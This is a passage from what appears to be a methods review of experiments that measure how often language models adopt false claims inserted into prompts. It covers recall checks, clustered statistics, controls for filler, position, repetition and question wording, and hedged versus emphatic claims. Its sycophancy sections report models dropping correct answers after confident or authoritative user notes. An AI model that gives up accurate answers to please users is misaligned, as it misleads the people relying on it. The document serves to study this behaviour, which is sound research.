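An overall rate mixes these two groups and can mislead. Llama and DeepSeek adopted the false answer at nearly the same overall rate, 81 and 80 per cent, but Llama adopted it more often in both groups. Llama could answer more of the questions, which lowered its overall rate. Because models differ in which questions they can answer, a fair comparison between two models would use only the questions that both could answer.

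The recall check should use the same question wording as the main test, because wording strongly affects how often models give a remembered answer. Fouilhé and colleagues used an unfinished sentence to check recall but a "Q:" and "A:" format for the main test on capitals. A single correct answer may also be a guess, especially when there are few possible answers, as with the 532 athletes in their materials, who shared only 33 sports. Asking each question in several wordings would reduce this problem but require more queries.

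A wrong answer differs from no answer because it may reflect a mistaken belief that the statement displaces. Lai and Huang therefore recorded errors and refusals separately, though they combined them in the "unknown" group. Mistaken answers may be easier to displace than correct ones. In a version of Jeripity Venkata's test that reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the test's false answer on 83 per cent of the questions it had got wrong and 57 per cent of those it had got right. The gap was 2 percentage points or less for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini.

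Unknown facts are better reported separately than discarded. They show how readily a model uses the prompt when it has no competing answer of its own, and removing them would leave a sample of mostly famous entities.

### Facts that change or are disputed

How often a fact changes may predict resistance better than how popular it is. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), whose experiments Augenstein later summarized, compared three kinds of fact. Static facts had no recorded edits in Wikidata, a public database, while changing facts had more than one. Disputed facts came from controversial Wikipedia articles in which editors had reversed each other's changes. The researchers gave Wikipedia passages to three models of about 7 billion parameters each, leaving some passages unchanged and replacing the answer in others with a similar one.

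A model counted as persuaded if it gave the passage's answer after reading the passage but not before. Llama 2 was persuaded in 78 per cent of cases for static facts, 61 per cent for changing facts and 64 per cent for disputed ones. Static facts also had the highest rate in the other two models. Among the changing facts, a version of Llama 2's persuasion score had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits and 0.10 with popularity. Edits also had the larger effect in a regression that included both, with standardized coefficients of −0.08 for edits and −0.05 for popularity, but the whole regression explained only 14 per cent of the variation.

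Marjanović and colleagues argue that training text contains several competing answers for a changing fact, which makes it harder for a prompt to change the model's answer. Their recall figures complicate this account because, without a passage, the models answered only 7 to 13 per cent of the static and changing questions correctly, so in most cases there was no correct memory to override. Passages about frequently edited facts may also be harder for models to use, for instance because they name several people who held the same office.

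Jeripity Venkata separates two properties of a model's memory of a fact. Strength is how often the model met the fact in training, estimated from page views. Uniqueness is how consistently the training text gave one answer, estimated from the number of Wikidata edits (more edits mean less uniqueness). A model might have read about a country's prime minister thousands of times, with a different name every few years, and so have a strong memory that is not unique. In the 450 PopQA questions, the two measures were unrelated (correlation −0.002). Only strength predicted resistance. The coefficient was −0.92 for page views and 0.02 for edits, and the latter was not significant.

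Jeripity Venkata suggests that the two studies disagree because PopQA contains mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, for which edits reflect routine upkeep. But Marjanović and colleagues also drew their static and changing facts from PopQA. The studies more likely disagree because Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact, while Jeripity Venkata counted all edits to the entity, including those unrelated to the question. The total number of edits to an entity is a poor measure of whether an answer has changed, so its failure to predict resistance is weak evidence against uniqueness.

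### Several stated answers for each entity

The stated answer affects the result too. Jeripity Venkata drew false answers at random from the same category, which sometimes produced absurd claims, such as that the father of the American senator Rand Paul was Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE. A model may reject such a claim because it is absurd, and not because the model has memorized the correct answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* describes removing 11 of its 200 questions because the false answer was implausible or the supposedly correct one was wrong.

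Using many stated answers for each entity makes the result depend less on any one answer. Fouilhé and colleagues paired each of 218 countries with nearly every other country's capital, giving 47,299 prompts. Du and colleagues used only two statements per entity in each wording, so one unusual answer could noticeably change that entity's result. They compensated by using many entities and relations.

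### Why thousands of prompts can be ten observations

Suppose a researcher tests ten countries with 200 false capitals each, making 2,000 prompts. The model always gives the real capital for six countries and never does for the other four, so it gives the real capital on 60 per cent of prompts. If the prompts were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 58 to 62 per cent. But the result depends entirely on the country, so the researcher has only ten independent observations. An interval calculated from the ten country averages runs from 23 to 97 per cent, and testing another 200 false capitals per country would not narrow it.

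Real results are rarely so uniform within a country. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey statistics for the cases in between:

design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of prompts per entity, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same entity. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. The last column shows the standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error.

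| Correlation within a country (ρ) | Independent observations in 2,000 prompts | Standard error of a 60% result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 96 | 5.0 points |
| 0.5 | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 10 | 15.5 points |

The simplest remedy is to average the results from all the prompts about an entity and treat the average as one observation. Another is to use clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups. Miller recommends them for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). They tend to be too small when there are few groups, and *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 groups.

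The right unit also depends on the claim. The 218 countries are nearly all that exist, so a claim about capitals involves little sampling error. For a claim about factual knowledge in general, the sample consists of relations, and Fouilhé and colleagues had six. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies the same reasoning to prompts, treating both questions and wordings as random samples from the larger sets a researcher could have used.

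### Comparing conditions and relations

To compare two kinds of statement, a researcher should use both on the same entities and analyse the difference for each one. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for paired scores, which also works for two conditions:

standard error = √( variance of the differences ÷ number of entities )

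In an invented example, the adoption rates for five countries are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent with a plain statement, and 15, 34, 56, 75 and 95 per cent with an emphatic one. The average rises by 5 points. The standard error of this increase is 20 points if we treat the two sets as unrelated, because the countries differ so much. But the difference within each country is always between 4 and 6 points, so the standard error is only 0.3 points if we pair the rates by country.

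For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the model adopted the stated answer, McNemar's test makes the same kind of comparison by counting only the questions on which the outcome changed. Lai and Huang used it to compare two instructions on 1,802 questions about recent events. One instruction told o4-mini to give the answer it believed, and the other told it to check the passage and base its answer mainly on it. Under the second instruction, the model switched to the false answer on 251 questions and away from it on 5. If the change of instruction had made no difference, the two numbers should have been similar.

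They estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the result. After 5,000 draws, the 95 per cent interval for the 13.7-point rise in adoption ran from 12.4 to 14.9 points. If an entity has several prompts, each draw has to keep them together, as *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does with related items.

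Real and invented entities cannot be paired in this way, so Du and colleagues used permutation tests. If the two groups did not differ, the labels "real" and "invented" would be interchangeable. The test therefore shuffles the labels many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, and the usual threshold for significance is 0.05.

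With 122 relations, about six tests would pass that threshold by chance if no real differences existed. Du and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit of its rank times 0.05 ÷ 122. This limit is about 0.0004 for the smallest p-value and about 0.03 for the 73rd. The method finds the largest p-value that meets its limit, then accepts it and every smaller one. It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results to 5 per cent, or about four of the 73 relations with a significant difference on open questions. The other 49 relations may also have real differences that 50 real and 50 invented names were too few to detect.

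## Controls for position, filler and question wording

Inserting "The capital of Slovenia is Lima" into a prompt adds a claim, but it also makes the prompt longer, mentions Slovenia and Lima, and sets up a sentence pattern that a model might continue. If the model's answers then differ, a statistical test can detect the difference but not which of these changes caused it. Researchers use controls to separate the effect of the claim from the effects of the other changes, with each control testing a different alternative explanation.

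| Control | Rival explanation |
|---|---|
| No statement | The model would have given the stated answer anyway |
| Statement about another entity | Any sentence of this kind would have changed the answer |
| True statement | The model prefers certain answer words, or ignores the prompt altogether |
| Filler of the same length | Extra text changes the answer, whatever it is about |
| Moved statement | The effect comes from the statement's place in the prompt |
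| Repeated statement | The effect comes from how often the words appear |
| Reworded question | The result holds for only one form of question |
| Independently written prompt | The result depends on some other choice by one research team |

### No claim, a claim about something else, and a true claim

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) used the first three controls in a small test of Claude Opus 5. The model had to report which of three colour codes belonged to an invented item, or abstain. When nothing in the prompt gave a code for the item, it abstained in all 36 trials. When a tool result (text that a program returns to the model) gave a wrong code, the model repeated that code in 14 of 24 trials. Guessing therefore cannot explain the wrong answers.

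In another 12 trials the tool result gave the right code, and the model repeated it 11 times, compared with 14 times in the 24 trials that gave a wrong code. Nothing in the model's input distinguished right codes from wrong ones, so the gap must come from chance or from incidental details. One such detail may be the code itself, since the model adopted SABLE in all eight trials that wrongly named it, ORCHID in four of eight and AMBER in two of eight. These numbers are small, but they are a good reason to use each stated answer equally often in every condition.

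A true statement is a more informative control when the model might already know the answer. Lai and Huang wrote three passages of similar length for each question: one with the true answer, one with a false answer and one with no answer. The true passages help show whether a model that resists false passages is judging them or ignoring everything it reads. They also make it possible to detect instructions that both increase adoption of false answers and reduce accuracy with true passages. On events from before the models' training ended, an instruction to check whether the passage was reliable, then answer from it or abstain, raised GPT-5.1's adoption of false answers from 43 to 75 per cent. It also cut the model's accuracy with true passages from 92 to 63 per cent, mostly because the model abstained. Another instruction, to beware of misleading passages and put the model's own knowledge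 first, restored 82.5 to 98.9 per cent of the answers that the checking instruction had displaced, and changed accuracy with true passages by less than one point.

Statements about other entities serve as a control for relevance. Du and colleagues found that relevant statements had significantly higher persuasion scores than these irrelevant ones for at least 83 per cent of relations in every Pythia model, and the difference tended to grow with model size. Relevance had a larger effect than either emphasis or negation on open questions, but not always on closed ones. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, both emphasis and negation had larger effects than relevance on closed questions.

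This result shows that the effect depends on which sentence is in the prompt, but not that it depends on the sentence's claim. A relevant statement also repeats the entity's name and usually gives a different answer from the irrelevant one. A stricter comparison keeps the answer the same, with "The capital of Slovenia is Lima" in one prompt and "The capital of Norway is Lima" in the other. If the Norway sentence also makes "Lima" more likely as Slovenia's capital, the effect may come from the word itself. Experiments with random words test this more directly.

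### The world-capitals test and its replication

The most extensive controls for one-sentence statements come from a replication of Yu and colleagues' world-capitals test. In the original test, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model gave the capital stated in the prompt 26 per cent of the time and the real one 43 per cent of the time. Larger models gave the real capital more often. Models also gave the stated capital more often when it was a little-known city, such as Palikir in Micronesia, than when it was a famous one, such as Beijing.

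Yu and colleagues then found one attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, that strongly favoured remembered capitals. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers giving the capital stated in the prompt to 86 per cent and cut the share giving the real capital to 4 per cent. The same change failed on a broader set of facts, with prompts such as "Apple A5 is developed by Google. Apple A5 is created by". There it reduced both stated and remembered answers. The head appeared to deal with geography, and Yu and colleagues warned that results from one template and one relation could not support general conclusions.

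The length of the false text may also matter. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) introduces ParaConflict, a dataset that covers six relations and presents each false claim both as a single sentence and as a fluent paragraph. In Gemma 2B, the researchers identified the four attention heads whose removal most increased the probability of the stated answer after a single sentence. After a paragraph, removing two of those heads lowered that probability. Results from short statements may therefore not carry over to long ones, even in the same model.

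Fouilhé and colleagues ran the capitals test on 31 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters: seven Pythia, four GPT-2, eleven Qwen3 and nine Ministral-3 models. They added athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters, company founders and official languages from ParaConflict. Replacing the one-sentence statement with a fluent paragraph raised adoption in every model, by a median of 19 percentage points.

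Larger models did tend to give more remembered answers, with a rank correlation of 0.53 over all models and relations, probably partly because they know more. With no false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model answered 13 per cent of the questions correctly and the largest 53 per cent. The trend also varied between model families. For capitals, the correlation was 1.00 in the four GPT-2 models but only 0.14 in the six post-trained Qwen3 models (those trained further after the base stage). For company headquarters, it was −0.56 in the Pythia models, so larger models tended to give fewer remembered answers.

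Post-training itself had no consistent effect.

| Post-trained models, compared with their base models | Change in remembered capitals | Average change over six relations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −10 points | −13 points |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +41 points | +21 points |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −14 points | −5 points |

The differences are even larger in individual results than in the averages. For book authors, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model loses 60 points, while the Ministral-3 Instruct model of the same size gains 62. A finding that chat models follow the prompt more than base models could therefore hold for one company's models but not another's.

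Two choices limit what these comparisons show about models in ordinary use. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the same raw text to continue, without the formatting that marks the user's and the model's turns in a chat. They did this because adding it only for the post-trained models would have mixed the effects of training and the prompt. But people normally use chat models with that formatting, and the models may respond differently without it. The ten-token limit on answers also left the Ministral-3 Reasoning models almost no room to reason.

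### Rewording the question

The wording of the question had the largest effect of anything Fouilhé and colleagues tested. They put five endings after the same false statement:

- "Q: What is the capital of Slovenia? A:"
- "The capital of Slovenia is"
- "Slovenia's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Slovenia is"
- "Of course, the capital of Slovenia is"

Qwen3-14B favoured the real capital on 0 per cent of 2,000 prompts with the first ending, 71 per cent with the second and 95 per cent with the last. Qwen3-32B went from 2 per cent with the first ending to 95 per cent with the last. The maximum swing in the results across all 31 models was 95 points, although the paper's abstract gives it as 80. The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates was only 7 to 16 points in the GPT-2 models, but reached 90 points in Pythia, 92 in the Qwen3 base models and 82 in Ministral-3.

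The five endings differ slightly in meaning. After a false statement, "Of course, the capital of Slovenia is" could easily introduce a correction, which would favour the real capital. But this cannot fully explain the results, because the plain unfinished sentence has no such cue and still produced the real capital 71 per cent of the time, even though it repeats the opening words of the false statement, which should make the stated answer easy to copy.

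The swings also affect how to interpret the results on post-training. With the question-and-answer form, post-training reduced how often Qwen3-14B favoured the real capital by 26 points, almost to zero. The post-trained model still favoured the real capital nearly every time after "Of course", so it still had the facts but had become less likely to use them with the question-and-answer form. From that form alone, a researcher could easily have concluded that the model always adopts a false statement about a capital.

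Instructions need the same care, because a single instruction may contain several requests. In Lai and Huang's tests, o4-mini adopted false answers 34 per cent of the time when told to give the answer it believed, and 87 per cent of the time when given a checking instruction. But the checking instruction also told the model to base its answer on the passage. To separate the two requests, Lai and Huang wrote a version that gave the passage priority without asking for a check, and tried it on 902 questions about more recent events. Giving the passage priority raised adoption, and adding the request to check then lowered it in all five models compared. The request to check therefore helped on those questions, although the combined instruction had looked harmful earlier.

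### Filler and position

Filler is text with no bearing on the answer. Researchers use it to test whether a longer prompt alone can change what a model says, and there is good evidence that it can. *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) gave models irrelevant documents along with questions they could answer, and told them to use their own knowledge. Most of the models still replied more than half the time that they did not know. OpenAI's o1 was an exception. On one of the datasets, more forceful instructions brought the rate of these replies below 5 per cent for every model.

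Fouilhé and colleagues placed filler between the false statement and the question, such as a passage about plant cells or a series of true statements about other countries' capitals. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the Pythia models favoured the stated capital over the real one.

| Pythia model | No filler | 128 tokens about plant cells | 128 tokens about other capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
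| 160 million | 96 | 93 | 70 |
| 410 million | 89 | 90 | 49 |
| 1 billion | 84 | 70 | 52 |
| 1.4 billion | 47 | 95 | 34 |
| 2.8 billion | 29 | 93 | 41 |
| 6.9 billion | 54 | 81 | 36 |
| 12 billion | 51 | 62 | 31 |

In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, a passage about plant cells raised adoption of a false capital from 29 to 93 per cent. A researcher who had replaced the short statement with a persuasive passage of similar length might have credited the increase to the passage's arguments. Filler statements about other capitals usually lowered adoption, so the subject of the filler matters as well as its length.

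The effect of the plant-cell passage varied among models in newer families. It raised adoption by 18 points in Qwen3-1.7B and 23 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Reasoning model, but lowered it by 28 points in Qwen3-4B and 39 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that, where adoption fell, the filler diluted the false statement and allowed the remembered answer to return. But they kept the false statement in every prompt with filler, so the results cannot separate a change in the statement's influence from a change in the model's recall. Testing filler without the statement would help to separate them.

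Moving the statement while keeping the text the same tests for effects of position. With the plant-cell passage as filler, Fouilhé and colleagues found that adoption in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was 93 per cent when the statement came before the passage and 41 per cent when it came after, just before the question. Without filler the rate was 29 per cent, so most of the increase depended on having the passage between the statement and the question. When the filler was statements about other capitals, adoption was usually lowest with the false statement in the middle. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model with 512 tokens of this filler, adoption was 8 per cent in the middle and 30 per cent at the start.

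Position also matters when a prompt contains two competing claims. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) studied which sources models prefer by showing them two conflicting tables about an invented entity, each attributed to a different source, such as a government agency or a social media user. They ran all 7,440 pairs in both orders. Averaging the two orders cancels a general preference for whichever table comes first, which might otherwise look like a preference for a source. In experiments with chat models, position can also vary in another way, because the same sentence can appear in the system message or the user's message.

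### Repeating the statement

A second copy of a sentence adds no evidence, so any extra adoption must come from the repetition. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a second copy raised adoption to between 85 and 97 per cent in every Pythia model, compared with a range of 29 to 96 per cent for a single copy. Four or eight copies had little further effect.

Related effects appear in newer models and with longer texts. Schuster and colleagues found that 13 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) generally preferred claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, but repeating the claim from the less trusted source could reverse this preference. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models web documents that opposed their initial answers to disputed yes-or-no questions. Several paraphrases of one document changed 70 to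 77 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, while several different documents changed 63 to 68 per cent.

When answers changed, it took an average of 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases but only 1.3 to 1.5 different documents, so each paraphrase was not necessarily more persuasive than each new document. These averages leave out the questions on which the answer never changed, so the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty. The results are still a reason for caution when comparing a sentence with a paragraph, because a paragraph that states the false answer four times may owe its effect to the repetition rather than to its arguments.

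### Writing the whole prompt again

Changing one feature at a time cannot reveal a problem that all the versions share. Bronder first compared two places for a wrong colour code. The model adopted the code in 14 of 24 trials when it appeared in the tool result, and in none of the 22 scorable trials when it appeared in an earlier assistant message. The difference appeared again in a second run four days later (7 of 24 and 0 of 24) and was statistically significant. Taken alone, these results would suggest that models give tool results more weight than ordinary text.

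Bronder then rewrote the prompt to mention two records in advance and put both in the user's final message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model now adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when the tool result contained it and in all 60 when the ordinary text did, so the tool result no longer had an advantage. The original finding was reproducible, but it depended on comparing the tool result with an assistant message that had almost no influence on the model. A different author, working only from a description of the experiment, might have chosen a different comparison.

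Adoption from the tool result fell by half between the two identical runs, which were four days apart and used the same model name and settings. The p-value is 0.08 or 0.02, depending on the statistical test, so the drop could be chance or an unannounced change to the service. Researchers who run different conditions on different days could mistake such a change for an effect of the wording.

A comparison intended to test one change to a prompt may include a second. Jeripity Venkata reminded chat models of their original answers in two ways before showing them a false sentence. When the reminder quoted the original answer back to the model in a single message, GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98 per cent of the time and DeepSeek V3 did so 80 per cent of the time. When the original answer appeared in an earlier turn of the conversation, the rates fell to 84 and 53 per cent. Jeripity Venkata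 attributes the difference to the structure of the conversation, but only the second version introduced the false sentence with the words "New source disagrees". Those words may have made the models less likely to adopt the false answer, and using the same introduction in both prompts would show whether they did.

### A minimal design

A reader could run a small version of the test with 60 countries and three false capitals for each, all real cities. The filler is one sentence on an unrelated subject, with as many tokens as the statement. The last two columns give invented results, as percentages of answers.

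| Condition | Text before "What is the capital of Slovenia?" | Lima | Ljubljana |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement | (none) | 0 | 90 |
| False statement | The capital of Slovenia is Lima. | 60 | 35 |
| True statement | The capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana. | 0 | 98 |
| Other country | The capital of Norway is Lima. | 8 | 84 |
| Filler only | Plant cells have a rigid wall. | 0 | 88 |
| Statement, then filler | The capital of Slovenia is Lima. Plant cells have a rigid wall. | 66 | 28 |
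| Filler, then statement | Plant cells have a rigid wall. The capital of Slovenia is Lima. | 55 | 40 |
| Two copies | The capital of Slovenia is Lima. | 84 | 14 |

Each question about the model then has its own comparison.

| Question | Comparison | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model know the capital? | "Ljubljana" with no statement | 90% |
| Does added text alone disturb recall? | "Ljubljana": no statement minus filler only | 2 points |
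| Does the false statement change the answer, at equal length? | "Lima": false statement minus filler only | 60 points |
| Does the statement have to be about Slovenia? | "Lima": false statement minus other country | 52 points |
| Does the model use correct information? | "Ljubljana": true statement minus no statement | 8 points |
| Does position matter? | "Lima": statement first minus filler first | 11 points |
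| Does repetition matter, at equal length? | "Lima": two copies minus filler, then statement | 29 points |

In this example, most of the effect depends on the statement being about Slovenia. Position matters a little and repetition matters more. The true statement added 8 of a possible 10 points.

The three conditions without a false capital need 60 prompts each and the other five need 180 each, for a total of 1,080. The researcher should run the whole set again with a second wording of the question, such as "Which city is Slovenia's capital?", and a third time with a version that a colleague has written from a description of the conditions, without seeing the original prompts or results. This brings the total to 3,240. Chat models should receive the prompts in their usual chat format, with enough room to finish an answer. Sending the prompts in random order prevents a change in the service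 from affecting one condition more than another, and repeating the set on another day shows how stable the rates are.

Pairing the conditions by country gives 60 differences for each comparison, and the confidence interval is calculated from those differences. Results for the three versions of the prompt should be reported separately, because an average could hide a swing like that of Qwen3-14B. If the false statement has an effect of 60 points with one wording and 5 with another, it is fair to report the effect as a range from 5 to 60 points.

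## Hedged, plain and emphatic wording

"The capital of Slovenia is definitely Oz" expresses more confidence than "The capital of Slovenia is probably Oz". If a language model treats an inserted statement as testimony, meaning evidence from a speaker who could be wrong, the confident version should change its answer more. Experiments show that hedging usually makes a statement affect the answer considerably less. There is much less evidence that adding "definitely" to a plain statement makes it affect the answer more.

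### A benchmark for testimony

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how a sensible reader would respond. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of testimony. It is the probability that someone would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if it were false. Suppose a model gives a prior probability of 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, to Oz being the capital. If people are nine times as likely to say "probably Oz" when Oz is the capital as when it is not, the odds rise to 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08. If the ratio for "definitely Oz" is 99, the odds rise to 99 to 99, a probability of 0.50. The table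 adds a plain statement and two other priors. All the ratios here and in the table are invented.

| Prior probability of Oz | After a hedged statement (ratio 9) | After a plain statement (ratio 30) | After an emphatic statement (ratio 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

Adoption should therefore rise with stated confidence, by an amount that depends on the prior. Replacing "probably" with "definitely" adds about 42 percentage points when the prior is 0.01, 18 when it is 0.30 and only 1 when it is 0.0001. Two studies can find very different effects of confidence because one used harder questions. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, avoid this problem because a given likelihood ratio adds the same amount to them whatever the prior. A ratio of 9 adds 2.2, and a ratio of 99 adds 4.6.

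The rule does not determine the ratios. People often say "definitely" because someone has just doubted them, so a statement with "definitely" may not be better evidence than a plain one.

### The levels that researchers compared

Most studies compare only two levels of confidence, and not always the same two. Du and colleagues (2024) compared plain statements with emphatic ones. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) compared hedged statements with plain ones. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) compared high confidence with low confidence and had no plain version. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) presented an answer either as a candidate or as correct. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) included hedged, plain and emphatic statements.

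| Study | Less confident | More confident |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | The capital of Slovenia is Oz. | Definitely, the capital of Slovenia is Oz. |
| Ni | I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure. | The answer is B. |
| Seo and colleagues | I am not very sure that the answer is X. | I am very sure that the answer is X. |
| Awuni and colleagues | Candidate answer: X. | Correct answer: X. |
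| Du, Wastl and colleagues | The capital of France might be London. | The capital of France is definitely London. |

Ni compares a plain statement with a hedged one, while the 2024 comparison is between a plain statement and a more emphatic one, so the two results measure different things. Ni's hedged sentence expresses doubt three times ("I think", "probably" and "not sure"), so a single "probably" might have a smaller effect. All of these statements affirm an answer, so neither comparison tests how confidence changes the effect of a denial such as "definitely not Oz".

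### Does "definitely" strengthen a plain statement?

Du and colleagues found that emphatic statements tended to have higher persuasion scores than plain ones on closed (yes-or-no) questions, but not on open ones. The effect held across the six Pythia models and was largest in those with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Du and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be worse at using the prompt, while larger ones may have firmer knowledge. These suggestions might explain the differences between models, but not why the effect appears mainly on closed questions.

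Their suspicion that "definitely" simply encourages "yes" fits the pattern better. When the question is whether Ljubljana is the capital, encouraging "yes" would raise the persuasion score even though it would move the model away from Oz.

Du, Wastl and colleagues guarded against this bias by asking two questions. After the statement "The capital of France is definitely London", they asked whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. They counted the statement as adopted only if the model answered "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, because a general preference for either word cannot produce both answers. They also excluded any fact that a model got wrong without the statement. Their benchmark, EoBench, contains 3,462 false claims, each worded in 19 ways, and their analysis covers 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

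One study ranked 19 wordings by how often each model adopted the claim. Statements with "might" ranked significantly lower than chance, but neither plain statements nor statements with "definitely" differed significantly from chance. This is evidence that hedging matters more than emphasis. "Definitely" could still have a small advantage over the plain statement, because the test compared each wording only with a random ranking.

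An older paper, *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), tested 50 expressions of certainty, uncertainty or source. Each prompt put a phrase such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's" after a question, and the model completed the sentence with its own answer. The paper reported that high certainty lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points. Because the prompts contained no claim for the model to adopt, this result is not evidence that confident claims backfire.

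The models are also old. GPT-3 averaged 47 per cent accuracy after phrases expressing uncertainty and 40 per cent after phrases expressing certainty. Much of the gap came from phrases that take the answer's truth for granted. One of these, "We realize it's", cut accuracy on capitals to 14 per cent, while many other phrases gave perfect scores. GPT-4 answered 82 per cent of trivia questions correctly after hedges and 79 per cent after phrases that stressed certainty.

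### How much does hedging weaken a statement?

Ni measured the effect of hedging in one model, Qwen3.5-27B, using exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro collection, reduced to four options each. The main experiment used 300 questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven preliminary trials. Each note added to a prompt recommended the wrong option that the model had been most likely to choose. Without a note, the model got 0.9 per cent of the questions wrong. With one, nearly all its errors were the recommended option, so the error rate is close to the rate at which the model adopted the recommendation.

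The error rate averaged 16 percentage points higher with plain wording than with hedged wording. When a persuasive but false explanation followed the recommendation, the difference was 27 points. The effect also depended on who had supposedly written the note. The table gives error rates (%) for notes placed between the options and the instruction to answer.

| Supposed author | Hedged | Plain | Hedged, with false explanation | Plain, with false explanation |
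|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 6.6 | 17.8 | 21.0 | 26.8 |
| Professor of the subject | 13.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 | 78.5 |
| Session organiser | 12.2 | 49.9 | 32.0 | 81.9 |

Without the explanation, removing the hedge raised the error rate by 11 percentage points for a participant's note and 38 for the organiser's. The gap is narrower in log-odds, where the increases are 1.1 and 2.0. Responding more to the organiser's confidence could be sensible, since confidence is better evidence when it comes from someone likely to know the answer.

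The position of the note also mattered. Ni placed it at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions, which precede the user's text), at the start of the user's message, just before the question, or after the answer options. Averaged over the organiser's and participant's notes, a note without an explanation caused the most errors after the options, with an error rate of 21.7 per cent, compared with 10.9 per cent in the system message. With a false explanation the pattern reversed, and the error rate was 67.2 per cent just before the question and 40.4 per cent after the options.

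Moving the note from the system message to the start of the user's message changed the error rate by only 3.4 points without an explanation and 5.6 with one. The note comes before the question in both places, so its position relative to the question seems to matter much more than which message contains it. A study that compares a system message with a later user message may therefore be measuring the effect of position.

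An independently written prompt reproduced the position results. Another, which used only notes without explanations, gave smaller effects of confidence, source and position. Some of the model's answers were unfinished, and only the confidence effect would have kept its direction no matter how they ended.

A second experiment used 100 questions that the model answered correctly only some of the time. When its first answer was right, the model still answered wrongly 27.6 per cent of the time after another participant recommended a wrong answer. This rate was 1.9 per cent if the prompt also showed the model its earlier reasoning and answer, and 1.0 per cent if the prompt attributed the same reasoning to another participant. Most of the reduction therefore did not depend on the model seeing the text as its own.

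The earlier reasoning also made the model harder to correct. When its first answer was wrong, a note naming the right option led to a correct answer 80.2 per cent of the time without the reasoning and 23.3 per cent with it. The reasoning therefore acted much like a stronger prior, although it gave the model no new information about the question.

The results above come from one model and one type of question. Awuni and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters, on questions in six African languages. After a model answered correctly, they sent a follow-up message in English that presented a wrong answer as either possible or correct, using three pairs of wordings. Presenting the wrong answer as correct rather than possible raised adoption by 42.5 points with the labels "Candidate answer" and "Correct answer", and by 28.5 and 20.1 points with the other two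 pairs. The average increase was 30.4 points, ranging from 9.2 to 47.0 across models.

Asking the model to verify the answer independently increased the effect of confident wording. The request cut adoption of a merely possible answer from 54.1 to 26.8 per cent, but adoption of an answer presented as correct fell only from 74.7 to 67.0 per cent. The effect was therefore about 20 percentage points without the request and 40 with it. Adding "check carefully" to every prompt as a precaution may double the effect being measured.

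Seo and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 14 open-weight models and about 42,600 factual questions. They expressed a user's opinion in 21 ways, arranged in eight groups such as confidence, expertise and social pressure. For each group, they measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst wordings. Confidence was among the three groups with the largest gaps, and "I am not very sure that the answer is X" was the least persuasive wording whether X was right or wrong. They included no plain version, so their results do not show whether doubt or certainty causes the gap. The EoBench rankings suggest that doubt matters more.

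The other two influential groups were the source of the opinion and whether the user and model supposedly shared it. The strongest single wording was "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered accuracy from 57 to 28 per cent when X was wrong. But this wording also changes the question, because X is then the literal answer to what "we" think, even if it is false. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply be continuing the scenario.

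### Why studies disagree about authority

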